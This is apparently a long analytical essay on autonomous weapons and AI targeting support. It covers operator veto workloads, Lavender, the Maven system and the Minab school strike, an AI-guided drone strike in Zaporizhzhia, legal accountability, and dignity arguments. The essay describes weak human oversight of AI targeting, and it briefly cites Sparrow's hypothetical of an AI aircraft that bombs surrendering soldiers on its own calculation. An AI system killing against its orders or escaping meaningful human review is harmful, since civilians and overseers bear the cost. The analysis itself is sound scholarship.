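Even a careful operator with a good screen can miss an error while busy checking another target. Suppose each munition in veto mode proposes a target once every ten minutes on average, at random times. The operator needs 30 seconds to check a proposal and has 30 seconds to veto it. Any proposal that arrives during another check gets less than 30 seconds, so assume the operator does not veto it.

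With ten munitions, a proposal arrives every minute on average. The operator takes 30 seconds to check a proposal, and in that time an average of half a proposal more arrives and goes through unchecked. The operator therefore misses half a proposal for every one checked, so a third of the attacks have no human check. With two munitions the share is about 9%, and with twenty it is 50%.

The operator of ten munitions is busy for only a third of the time. A commander who judged the workload by idle time would conclude that the operator could handle more munitions. Boardman and McNeish accept that there may be more systems than humans can supervise, and that limits set beforehand may then be the only feasible form of control. Because a munition in this group has no operator for a third of its attacks, its limits have to be as strict as they would be if it never had one.

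### Lavender and the 20-second check

The same problem arises with decision-support systems. It became a public controversy in April 2024, when the magazine *+972* published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

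The Israeli military replied that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept, based on later reporting by *The Washington Post*.

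If that is right, more vigilant analysts would not have solved the problem. An analyst who applies a low threshold as ordered is not showing automation bias. A force can therefore train its reviewers well and still approve many wrong targets, because its commanders decide how much doubt to tolerate.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States relied on a decision-support system on a much larger scale when it went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir for the Pentagon, combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, image-recognition models mark possible targets with yellow boxes. A user can select a target, compare available aircraft and weapons, order the strike and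 watch the result. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, help users search and summarise documents. Human analysts remain responsible for checking the image-recognition models' labels.

Using Maven, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which CSIS describes as ten times what had been possible before. By the 38th day the total had passed 13,000, according to a White House count cited in Klare (2026), *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

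A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. A ten-minute review of each would take about 167 person-hours. Fourteen people working 12-hour shifts could do that in a day, so a large headquarters could easily have reviewed each target for ten minutes.

Neither number measures how long anyone spent reviewing a target. The 86 seconds is the average gap between strikes, but many people can review targets at the same time, and they can start long before the war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the United States has compiled lists of fixed sites, such as military bases, over decades, and that military lawyers examine them. Reviewers then look at each site again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A site might have had hours of review over the years and a few seconds in the final week. Only the system's logs and the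 reviewers' accounts could establish how much time each site received.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 did in the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour because it removes clerical work. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, who recalled that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

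By those numbers, work that once took staff 100 hours, including three hours of analysis, now takes one hour in total. Even if Maven did all the gathering, human analysis time would have fallen by at least two-thirds. The figures are rough and come from different settings, and one hour with everything on a single map may be more useful than three with scattered printouts. Still, they suggest that people now spend less time on analysis as well as on clerical work.

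Speed also creates pressure to approve. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former State Department official Steven Feldstein says that forces use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. In such a headquarters, a reviewer who rejects a target lowers the number their superiors use to measure success. Feldstein also calls the time for review "exceedingly small", but he gives no measurements.

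### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor reports 156 civilians killed, 120 of them children; other counts reach 175 or more. The Associated Press reconstructed the attack in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), published by the radio station 95.5 WSB. The AP concluded that at least one American missile had hit the school, but could not determine how many munitions struck or compile a complete list of the dead.

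The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite images that Amnesty International analysed and Air Force Times described. By 2026 the school had its own website.

By 26 November 2026, almost nine months after the strike on a school in Iran, the Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation. Members of Congress had demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump said in June that he did not think the United States was responsible. Two officials had already told The Intercept that the military's preliminary findings were that the United States was responsible (*Pentagon Report*, 2026).

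Everything known about the cause of the Minab school strike comes from press reports, which mostly cite unnamed officials and do not fully agree. In March, officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to be to blame and pointed to human error. Albergotti's sources likewise blamed the people who compile target lists, saying they had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) relays a July CNN report in which three sources said the military had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", although the target-development software displayed the alerts. According to The Decoder's summary, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but that the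 note went unseen because the military's systems were not connected.

Later reports attributed a larger role to Maven. In September, officials involved in the investigation cited rushed targeting, excessive reliance on Maven and outdated intelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Overreliance on Palantir AI System Contributed to US Strike* (2026). The unreleased review reportedly also found that cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm contributed. In October, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The article also reports the personal belief of David Petraeus, a retired general, that a human made the final decision.

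Most of these reports could be true at once. Human analysts may have listed the base years ago, Maven may have passed the entry on as a recommendation, and reviewers may have approved it without current information. In that case the software worked as designed, but the design would still deserve criticism because it let a target with an outstanding warning proceed to a strike. A stricter design would have withheld the site until someone verified it again.

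Later reviewers did not remove the site from the list, whoever first put it there. Albergotti explains that reviewers who did not compare current satellite photographs with older ones would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. If three reviewers each miss 10% of errors and work from separate information, all three will miss about one error in 1,000. But if they all look at the same outdated entry, they may all miss the same error, and the second and third reviewers add almost nothing.

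### When approval counts as control

According to all of these accounts, no autonomous weapon was involved at Minab. If Petraeus is right, a human made the final decision, and the strike would have satisfied any rule that requires only human approval. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that such approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

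Adding a human reviewer meets the requirement for oversight only if the reviewer can find errors and act on them. A force can test this by planting wrong targets during ordinary shifts as well as in formal trials. It can check whether reviewers have a source of information other than the software, and whether anyone who refused a target suffered for it. It can also base the number of targets on the number of reviewers available, and let the rate of strikes fall when there are too few reviewers.

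It must also look at what happened after each strike. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking a decision afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine made it. The American military is poorly equipped to do this. In March 2026 it said it had "no way of knowing" whether AI had played a part in particular airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Without that record, nobody can calculate how many of the software's errors its supervisors catch.

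Until a force has measured the share of machine errors its operators catch, it has no basis for relaxing the other requirements because a human is present. If a loitering munition's operator catches almost none of them, the munition needs the same proof of software reliability and the same mission limits as one launched without an operator.

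## Who answers for an unlawful killing

If an operator wrongly approves an attack on an ambulance, investigators can start with that person, even if the software or the pace of work contributed more to the mistake. But when a munition without a radio link attacks the ambulance, nobody chose that vehicle. This may create a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be blamed.

### Matthias on control

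*The responsibility gap* (Andreas Matthias, 2004) starts from the widely accepted view that a person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could freely have chosen to act differently. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually has that control. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who uses it as described is responsible for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does something else. Similarly, you are at fault if a candle burns down your house, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes.

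A machine that learns upsets this arrangement because it changes its own rules after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a self-adjusting lift that leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift's average waiting times will approach the best possible, but could not have predicted this incident. Matthias concludes that blaming makers or operators would be unjust because neither group has enough control over such machines. Society must then either accept the gap in responsibility or give up the machines, and he considers giving them up unrealistic.

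Matthias's argument does not fit most of today's weapons closely, because their makers normally stop the software from learning before launch. A fixed neural network still poses a milder version of the problem, since engineers cannot read what it has learned and have to infer it from tests. Matthias rejects statistics as an answer because a good average does not rule out errors. But a commander who knows that a munition misidentifies one vehicle in a hundred can still decide not to launch it. Drunk drivers are likewise held responsible even though they cannot predict whom they will hit.

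### Sparrow on just war

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There is no malfunction and no confusion in its orders. It may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument that nobody can fairly face one here runs as follows:

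1. A war can be just only if someone can justly answer for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers cannot, because they built the machine to make its own choices.
3. The commander cannot, to the extent that the decision came from the machine and not from the orders.
4. The machine cannot, because it is hard to see how anyone could hold it responsible.
5. It is therefore unethical to use such machines in war.

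He gives several reasons for the first premise. Killing people when no one will answer for it treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The rules of war will also have little effect unless courts have someone to prosecute. The legal version of the fourth premise, given in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), is that an AI system lacks legal personhood, intent or capacity.

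One reply is that ordinary war also produces deaths for which nobody is to blame, as when a well-made shell goes astray. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap and that such a gap need not be a problem. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen, but he objects to weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for the casualties, among which he includes anti-personnel mines. The dispute therefore depends partly on how often investigators of a wrongful death would find nobody at fault, and there have been too few cases to tell.

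### What more autonomy does to the argument

Sparrow uses "autonomous" more narrowly than the Pentagon does, for machines that act on something like their own desires, beliefs and values. He thinks "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. A drone that searches for propane tanks because engineers trained it to serves other people's ends, so by Sparrow's account those people can answer for what it does.

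As machines become more independent, the case against blaming their programmers grows stronger. It is less clear whether the same is true for commanders, who become less able to predict what a weapon will do but have better reason to know that they can't predict it. *Warfare* (2026) suggests that the person who chose to use the weapon may be a better candidate for blame than the weapon, but acknowledges that blaming that person can seem unfair when the machine does something unforeseen.

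The premise that a machine cannot answer for a killing grows weaker as machines come closer to moral agency, because a full moral agent could take the blame itself. The gap in responsibility would therefore be widest for machines that are too independent for anyone else to answer for them but cannot yet answer for themselves. Sparrow expects even very advanced AI to fall in this "grey area". Current weapons are not that independent, and the difficulty in assigning blame for what they do is mostly one of proof.

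### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The strike of 6 July 2026 shows what investigators can prove about such a weapon. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported for *The New York Times* that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where it was to use its training to choose its exact target, most likely propane tanks. On the way in, it crashed into a wall and exploded. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) identifies the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

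On the day of the attack, the regional governor reported two dead and nine injured, including a boy of eight, and said that a drone had struck the station's grounds (prm.ua, *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*). Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drone was flying in a group of about six, so both descriptions of the impact could be right.

Ukrainian investigators gave several reasons for thinking that the drones flew without operators. The drones carried cameras but no antennas, and none were transmitting radio signals. They contained Jetson Orin modules, small computers made by the American company Nvidia. The module from the fatal strike was not encrypted, so the investigators could see the terrain images the drone used to navigate and the code showing which kinds of object it had been trained to attack.

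This evidence is good for the type of drone but less complete for the one that killed three people. It comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. The reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed only that those photographs showed its product. As Meduza notes, the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the article.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz's doubt about who intended the deaths needs qualifying because, by Kramer's account, the operators chose the petrol station and left the software to choose only what to hit there. A drone without AI, flying to preset coordinates, could have struck the same wall.

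### Intent and knowledge

Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, normally requires prosecutors to prove that the accused acted with intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, the accused must have meant to cause it or been aware that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have read those words to require near certainty, so recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is not enough.

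For Zaporizhzhia, the most promising charge is intentionally directing an attack at a civilian object, which does not require any deaths. Autonomy hardly affects this charge. Prosecutors would have to prove that the station was civilian and that the accused knew the facts that made it so and chose it as the target. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these drones at petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres, for reasons that are unclear. A mission file containing the station's location would show that somebody chose it.

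It would be harder to prove that the accused intended the deaths. Anyone who sends an explosive drone to a city petrol station in the afternoon can expect people to be there, but prosecutors would need evidence that the accused was almost certain someone would die.

Autonomy makes a much greater difference when operators choose an area instead of a place. In the earlier example of a loitering munition searching for ordinary trucks, each six-hour flight had a 26% chance of at least one mistaken attack on a civilian vehicle. Over ten such flights, the chance rises to 1 − 0.74¹⁰, or about 95%. A commander could therefore be almost sure that the campaign would include a mistaken attack without being almost sure that any single flight would. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that international criminal law ties intent to a specific attack, and thinks a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while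 nobody is watching is unlikely to face prosecution.

Critics of the responsibility gap reply that releasing an unpredictable weapon is itself reckless. This moral argument is convincing when the commander knew of the danger and had a safer option. It is less useful at the International Criminal Court, because Article 30 of the court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, however, held in 2003, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Many national laws also punish reckless killing.

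### Command responsibility

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders liable for crimes by forces under their effective control. Prosecutors must prove that the commander knew of the crimes, or should have known in the circumstances, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I contain related duties. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) records that states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have also affirmed that accountability cannot pass to machines and that weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command.

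That affirmation does not establish which person to charge. A munition is not legally a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, so prosecutors have to show that a person under the commander committed one, such as the officer who launched the munition. If that officer lacked intent, there is no crime for which the commander could be liable.

It is also hard to prove that a commander "should have known" what a weapon would do, even if the commander had read its documentation. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that a fast system may give no warning before the harm occurs, and that the interval between authorisation and attack lets a commander deny knowledge of what the weapon did.

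The objection is strongest for a first accident. After that, commanders have been warned, provided that someone told them about it. According to Ukraine, Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, so its commanders had about two months to learn that the drones might hit buildings. But a drone without a link sends no video back, and a commander who never asks about results may not find out. A court could reasonably find that such a commander should have known, but it would need evidence that the information was available.

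### State responsibility

Under the articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a claimant against a state must show that the conduct was the state's and that it breached an international obligation, but does not have to identify a guilty individual. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) explains why autonomy makes little difference to whose conduct it was. Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organs counts as the state's own, and an army is such an organ whether a soldier or a machine carries out the final act.

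A claim against a state is harder to make when someone outside its armed forces launches the weapon. The claimant may then need to rely on Article 8, which covers people acting under a state's direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a high standard for control in 1986, when it held that financing, organising and equipping a rebel force, and even selecting its targets, were not enough. This standard could matter for tests like the one near Bakhmut, which a drone manufacturer ran.

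Autonomy can make a breach harder to prove, because many IHL duties depend on what the attackers expected and what precautions were feasible. A claimant may know that a munition hit a bus but not what target profile the munition used or what reconnaissance preceded the launch. Proof is less of a problem at Zaporizhzhia. If the Russian military sent the drone to a civilian petrol station, Russia is responsible for the attack even if no court identifies the operators.

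It is hard to make a state pay for an unlawful killing because international courts generally need the state's consent to hear a case against it. Nayak and colleagues give the example of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries, and for which no state was held accountable.

A proposed treaty clause on autonomous cyber weapons would make a state responsible for harm such a weapon caused within its authorised limits, whether or not a human chose the target. To avoid responsibility, the state would have to show both that its control over the system had scored above a threshold and that the harm came from behaviour outside the programmed limits. The score combines how well the state can understand, predict, override and audit the system with how much time it has to intervene.

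A drone without a link to its operator would score zero for override and for time to intervene. With the weights Nayak and colleagues use, it could score at most 0.60 out of 1, below the threshold of 0.98 for a wholly civilian target. They describe the weights as illustrative, so the exact figures mean little. But the effect is sensible, because a state that had given up the power to stop its weapon could not excuse a death by calling it a malfunction.

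### Manufacturer liability

People who sue a manufacturer normally have to prove that a defect or the company's carelessness caused the harm. This is harder with a trained model, because the network may make a certain proportion of errors without any faulty line of code. The company can reply that the buyer knew about the errors and accepted them. Matthias allows that a maker may still be to blame for failing to describe a machine's dangers in the manual. A failure to warn may therefore be easier to prove than a defect, if the claimant can obtain the test results and compare them with what the company told the buyer.

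American law also protects arms makers in wartime. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, passengers' relatives sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's air-defence system. A US appeals court dismissed the claims in 1992 because the law bars such suits over combat operations.

At Zaporizhzhia, the drone's failure to avoid a building might count as a defect in its navigation software, but the victims' families would have to sue a Russian military supplier during the war. A claim against Nvidia would face a different obstacle, since nothing suggests that its module malfunctioned. Nvidia makes the module for students, developers and startups, and it costs a few hundred dollars. The company says it does not sell the module in Russia and cannot track what resellers do with it. The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence found another of the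 modules in a Russian cruise missile, with markings dating it to March 2025, after Western export restrictions had begun. That finding supports tighter controls on resale. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants a treaty to make the companies that build autonomous weapons liable, and criticises the Geneva text for assigning them no responsibility.

### Assigning responsibility in advance

States could also decide before a launch who will answer for the result. Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that the holder of a particular office agree to take responsibility for whatever the machine does, even if that person has no other causal link to its actions. The reward for accepting that risk would be the prestige of the office.

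Such an agreement would give the relatives someone who had to explain the death and perhaps resign over it. It could not support a conviction for an intentional crime, because agreeing to answer for a killing is not the same as intending it. The office-holder would also need the power to refuse or withdraw the weapon. Otherwise, the arrangement would create another moral crumple zone at a higher rank.

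In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke answers Sparrow by dividing responsibility along the chain of command. The official who approved a munition, the planner who set its search area and the officer who launched it could each answer for their own decision. This is closer to how armies already work, and nobody has to accept blame for other people's mistakes. But some of the responsibility may fall to nobody. If the planner assumed that the engineers had tested for fog, and the engineers assumed that nobody would fly in fog, each can blame the other. To prevent this, orders would have to state who checks each condition of this kind.

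### War torts

In 2016 Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed "war torts" for cases in which an autonomous weapon does what looks like a war crime but no individual acted with criminal intent. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer pays compensation. Under her proposal, the state that used the weapon would be responsible for serious violations of IHL, and victims would not have to prove any individual's guilt.

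Much of this already follows from the law of state responsibility. The larger practical need is for a body that can hear victims' claims and order payment. Without one, compensation depends on whether the state is willing to pay. In the *Vincennes* case, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without accepting legal liability.

Compensation would give armed forces a financial reason to test their weapons and restrict where they fly. However, a rich state might treat the payments as a running cost, and relatives would not learn from a payment who made the decision or why. Sparrow thinks they are owed that explanation. Prosecutions would therefore still matter, and Nayak and colleagues point out that state responsibility does not prevent them.

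The families in Zaporizhzhia would have to prove that Russian forces launched the drone, that it caused the deaths and that the attack violated IHL, but they would not need to identify the operator. The Council of Europe set up a register in 2023 to record claims for damage from Russia's invasion, including the deaths of close relatives, but it does not itself award compensation.

### Records and command arrangements

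Each route depends on evidence that armed forces and companies would have to preserve before anything went wrong.

| Route | Records needed | Command arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and knowledge | Launch order, target profile, search limits, and what reconnaissance showed about civilians | One named officer approves each launch after seeing the test results |
| Command responsibility | Reports of accidents and near misses, with the date each reached the commander | Commanders must inspect results and suspend a weapon after an unexplained attack |
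| State responsibility and war torts | Serial numbers, launch times and places, software versions | An office outside the launching unit keeps the records and gives them to a court or claims body |
| Manufacturer liability | Test failures, design changes and warnings to the buyer | A named official accepts the known limits in writing and passes them on to crews |

A munition that destroys itself may also destroy its record of the attack. Forces can keep a copy of the mission file and the software on the ground, but these will not show what the camera saw in the last seconds. Weapons that attack without a communications link would need a recorder that survives the explosion, which would add weight and cost and might not work on a small drone. Where no recorder is practical, investigators will have to rely on wreckage, later surveillance and the instructions given before launch.

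Secret records are another obstacle. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* notes that a state can hold all the evidence needed to establish its responsibility and disclose none of it to its own public. Ukrainian investigators could read the Zaporizhzhia drone's targets only because the Russians had not encrypted the module. Armies have good reason to encrypt their weapons, since an enemy can use captured software to design decoys. A state could protect that information and still allow an investigation by giving the decryption keys to an independent body, which would release them to a court after a suspected unlawful killing.

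## Moral objections to letting machines decide to kill

Some critics would object to autonomous weapons even if an independent body could decrypt every record and name the person who must answer for a strike. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Christof Heyns (2017), a legal scholar and former United Nations Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, sorts the objections with two questions. He asks whether machines can choose targets at least as well as people do in the same situation, and whether they should have the power of life and death over people even if they can.

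Better technology could address objections about accuracy, such as the risk that software mistakes a hunter for a fighter. It could also narrow the responsibility gap, because people can more easily take responsibility for a weapon whose behaviour they can predict. But it could not address the objection that only a human may decide to kill.

### Arkin's case for machines without fear

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks accuracy could become an argument for autonomous weapons. In Heyns's account of this view, soldiers often break the law of war, partly because of fear, fatigue, anger or revenge, which machines do not feel. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a combatant may shoot to stay alive. A ground robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first, which would respect the legal presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. The philosopher Richard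 Dean (2022) explains in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect* that Arkin's supporters conclude that using machines may be a moral duty once they distinguish civilians from combatants better than people do.

The example of the patient robot mostly shows the benefit of taking soldiers out of danger, which does not require letting the robot decide whom to kill. The robot can wait because nobody dies if the enemy destroys it, but that is equally true of a robot that a soldier steers from a safe distance. And although a machine feels no desire for revenge, a vengeful commander can choose its targets.

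Testing Arkin's argument requires comparing soldiers and machines on the same kinds of mission, against enemies who try to deceive both. Heyns suggests that experts could look at the results of attacks and try to tell which ones a machine carried out. But a machine could pass that test by making the same mistakes as soldiers just as often, and Arkin's argument holds only if machines make fewer.

Suppose soldiers attack the wrong target in 1% of engagements (*p*₁) and machines in 0.5% (*p*₂). For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly

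*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

engagements of each kind, or about 4,700. Exercises could supply that many, but soldiers in an exercise are not afraid of dying, and Arkin's argument depends on what fear does to them. The study would also need a group of soldiers who operate robots remotely, since they are the more realistic alternative.

A lower error rate would not guarantee fewer wrongful deaths. If soldiers carried out 1,000 attacks with a 1% error rate, they would make 10 wrong attacks. If cheap machines cut the error rate to 0.5% but led the army to carry out 3,000 attacks, 15 would be wrong.

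### Ramos's firefight and the limits of human judgment

Ramos's mistake in Afghanistan does not fit Arkin's explanation well. His Rangers had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet in the Khowst mountains and already taken casualties, and he could hear unease in his squad leaders' voices. Fear and exhaustion may have played a part. But every report he received supported the same wrong conclusion, and a machine unaffected by either might have fired on those reports too. One of the two wounded Rangers nearly lost his eyesight to a ricochet.

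Ramos still wants a human to make the decision to kill in close combat. A figure in an upstairs window might be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot, and he argues that software only compares pixels with statistical patterns: "AI computes; it does not judge." He rejects the view of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and others that more data and computing power will overcome this limit.

This is an answer to Heyns's question about what machines can do, although Ramos presents it as a difference in kind. If a machine proved better than Rangers at telling laundry from an ambush, the person in the window would have little reason to care whether its method counted as judgment. The firefight doesn't prove that machines will never be better at this, particularly since human judgment failed there. It better supports Ramos's more modest idea of software that warns the human when reports conflict.

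### The dignity argument

The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that people and states have a duty not to delegate to a machine the authority to start using lethal force. Heyns develops the argument roughly as follows:

1. Killing a person, even lawfully, requires a human to consider whether it is necessary in that particular case.
2. Someone who activates a fully autonomous weapon decides in the abstract, without knowing whom it will kill or in what circumstances.
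3. The machine detects the actual person but cannot consider the case, because it does not understand what a life is worth or what it means to end one.
4. Therefore nobody has properly decided to kill that person. The killing is arbitrary, and it treats the person as an object to destroy.

Heyns compares autonomous weapons to laws that impose the death penalty on everyone who meets certain criteria. Human rights bodies widely regard those laws as violating the right to life because the laws prevent a judge from considering the individual case. He also cites a 2006 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court against a law that would have let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down. The court reasoned partly that shooting it down would violate the dignity of those on board, even if it saved people on the ground.

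Another objection is that a machine would not show mercy. The law permits many killings it does not require, so a soldier may spare a lawful target. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler had the chance to shoot down a damaged American B-17 bomber, which would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross. He escorted it to safety instead, whereas a machine with orders to attack enemy bombers would have fired.

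Human Rights Watch similarly objects that algorithms reduce people to data points. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), some states in the Geneva talks have also adopted the dignity argument.

### Missiles, mines and the chance of survival

Dean describes the now-standard reply that cruise missiles and artillery shells do not recognise anyone's humanity either. Gunners often never see the people they kill. If that is acceptable, it is hard to see why a machine's lack of understanding should matter.

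A defender of Heyns can answer that a human chose the gunners' target shortly before the shell landed. But then the moral problem is the time between the human decision and the death, which some autonomous weapons keep short. A commander who has just observed a trench and sends a drone to search it for two minutes has considered the attack about as carefully as an artillery officer would. Heyns accepts something like this, since he might allow a weapon to enter a building and kill one enemy commander if a human had identified that commander and the strike followed soon after launch.

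The comparison with landmines helps defenders of autonomous weapons less. Using mines shows their victims no respect at all, but most states have banned anti-personnel mines, so being no worse than a mine does little to justify a weapon. Amanda Sharkey (2018) agrees that other weapons and technologies compromise dignity. She advises critics of autonomous weapons to use several kinds of objection, not dignity alone.

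Another reply is that people have more reason to care about whether they will die than about who or what makes the decision. Suppose an attack on a village would probably kill ten residents if soldiers carried it out and two if machines did, and nobody knows in advance which ones. Every resident then has a better chance of surviving if machines carry it out. Heyns responds that the right to life protects a dignified life and not just survival, and that we prohibit torture even where it might save lives.

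The comparison with torture works poorly for the villagers, who would choose the machines for their own sake, but better for the enemy soldiers, who would suffer the indignity for the villagers' benefit. Those soldiers might also be more likely to survive against human attackers if mercy like Stigler's is more common than killing out of anger or revenge, though one famous story cannot establish that it is.

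### Leonard Kahn on whose dignity comes first

The philosopher Leonard Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, grants that killing by machine may express contempt for the enemy. He imagines a university building full of disease-carrying vermin. Few people would object to sending in a robot to exterminate the vermin, and using a similar robot against people seems to put people on the same level as vermin. He denies that this justifies a total ban.

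In Kahn's first example, an officer fighting a just war has to capture a position. The only soldiers available would probably attack civilians, while very advanced autonomous weapons would distinguish civilians accurately. Kahn thinks the officer may use the weapons. If capturing the position would also prevent large-scale assaults on civilians' dignity, he thinks the officer must use them. He reaches the same conclusion when a well-behaved company is available but the machines would be even more accurate.

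Kahn's reasoning depends on two levels of dignity. Violations of basic dignity, such as torture, rape and enslavement, damage a person's most fundamental ability to live a self-directed life. Preventing them takes priority over preventing lesser indignities. He puts needless danger to civilians in the basic category and contempt towards enemy soldiers in the lesser one, because contempt does not itself take away anyone's ability to live such a life.

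Critics can dispute that classification. Heyns compares treating a person as an object to slavery and rape, which Kahn counts as violations of basic dignity. But Kahn's conclusion requires no strict ranking, only that saving many civilians can outweigh an insult to soldiers.

The examples are less useful for deciding what to do now. Kahn concedes that the weapons available in 2022 were too crude to distinguish civilians reliably. He also doesn't let the officer use the same accurate machine under human supervision, which might protect civilians equally well and avoid the insult. His argument therefore supports unsupervised weapons only where supervision is impossible or would lead to more deaths.

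### Degrees, thresholds and attacks on objects

The arguments differ in how they respond to increasing autonomy and in whether they cover attacks on objects.

| Argument | Effect of more autonomy | Attacks on objects |
|---|---|---|
| Machines choose wrong targets | Grows by degrees as people check less of the software's work | Covered, since the object may be a home or an ambulance |
| Responsibility gap | Grows by degrees as people become less able to foresee the result | Covered |
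| Killing requires human deliberation | Begins when no human has really considered the attack | Covered only if people may die |
| Killing should leave room for mercy | Grows by degrees, and is complete when no human can hold fire | Covered only if people may die |
| Machines feel no fear or anger (in favour of autonomy) | Grows as machines replace soldiers in danger, with less gain over remote operators | Covered where frightened soldiers might fire at vehicles or buildings |

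Even the dignity argument, which sets a threshold, depends on matters of degree, so it does not divide weapons neatly into autonomous and semi-autonomous. Heyns would accept a human role limited to programming the weapon and being able to override it, as long as events move slowly enough for the person to have a real chance to intervene. In the loitering munition's veto mode, an operator might have enough time to do so with one munition but not with ten. An analyst who approves a name from a list after 20 seconds may also have deliberated too little, although no autonomous weapon is involved.

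The dignity argument also doesn't draw a clear line between attacks on people and attacks on objects. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous attacks against people would still allow such attacks on tanks, but tanks have crews. If nobody has considered the soldiers inside, the argument applies to them as much as to soldiers on foot. Heyns thinks bystanders killed in an attack, who would include the three people in Zaporizhzhia, are even more clearly reduced to objects. Tanks are easier to recognize than people and their legal status is more stable, and these are better reasons for treating them differently.

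A weapon that shoots down an incoming missile over empty sea does not violate anyone's dignity. An attack that kills nobody can still be dangerous, for example if software mistakenly destroys another country's unmanned radar during a crisis. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* points out that the arguments for a ban are not limited to lethal weapons and include concerns about peace and global stability.

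### Public support in nine countries

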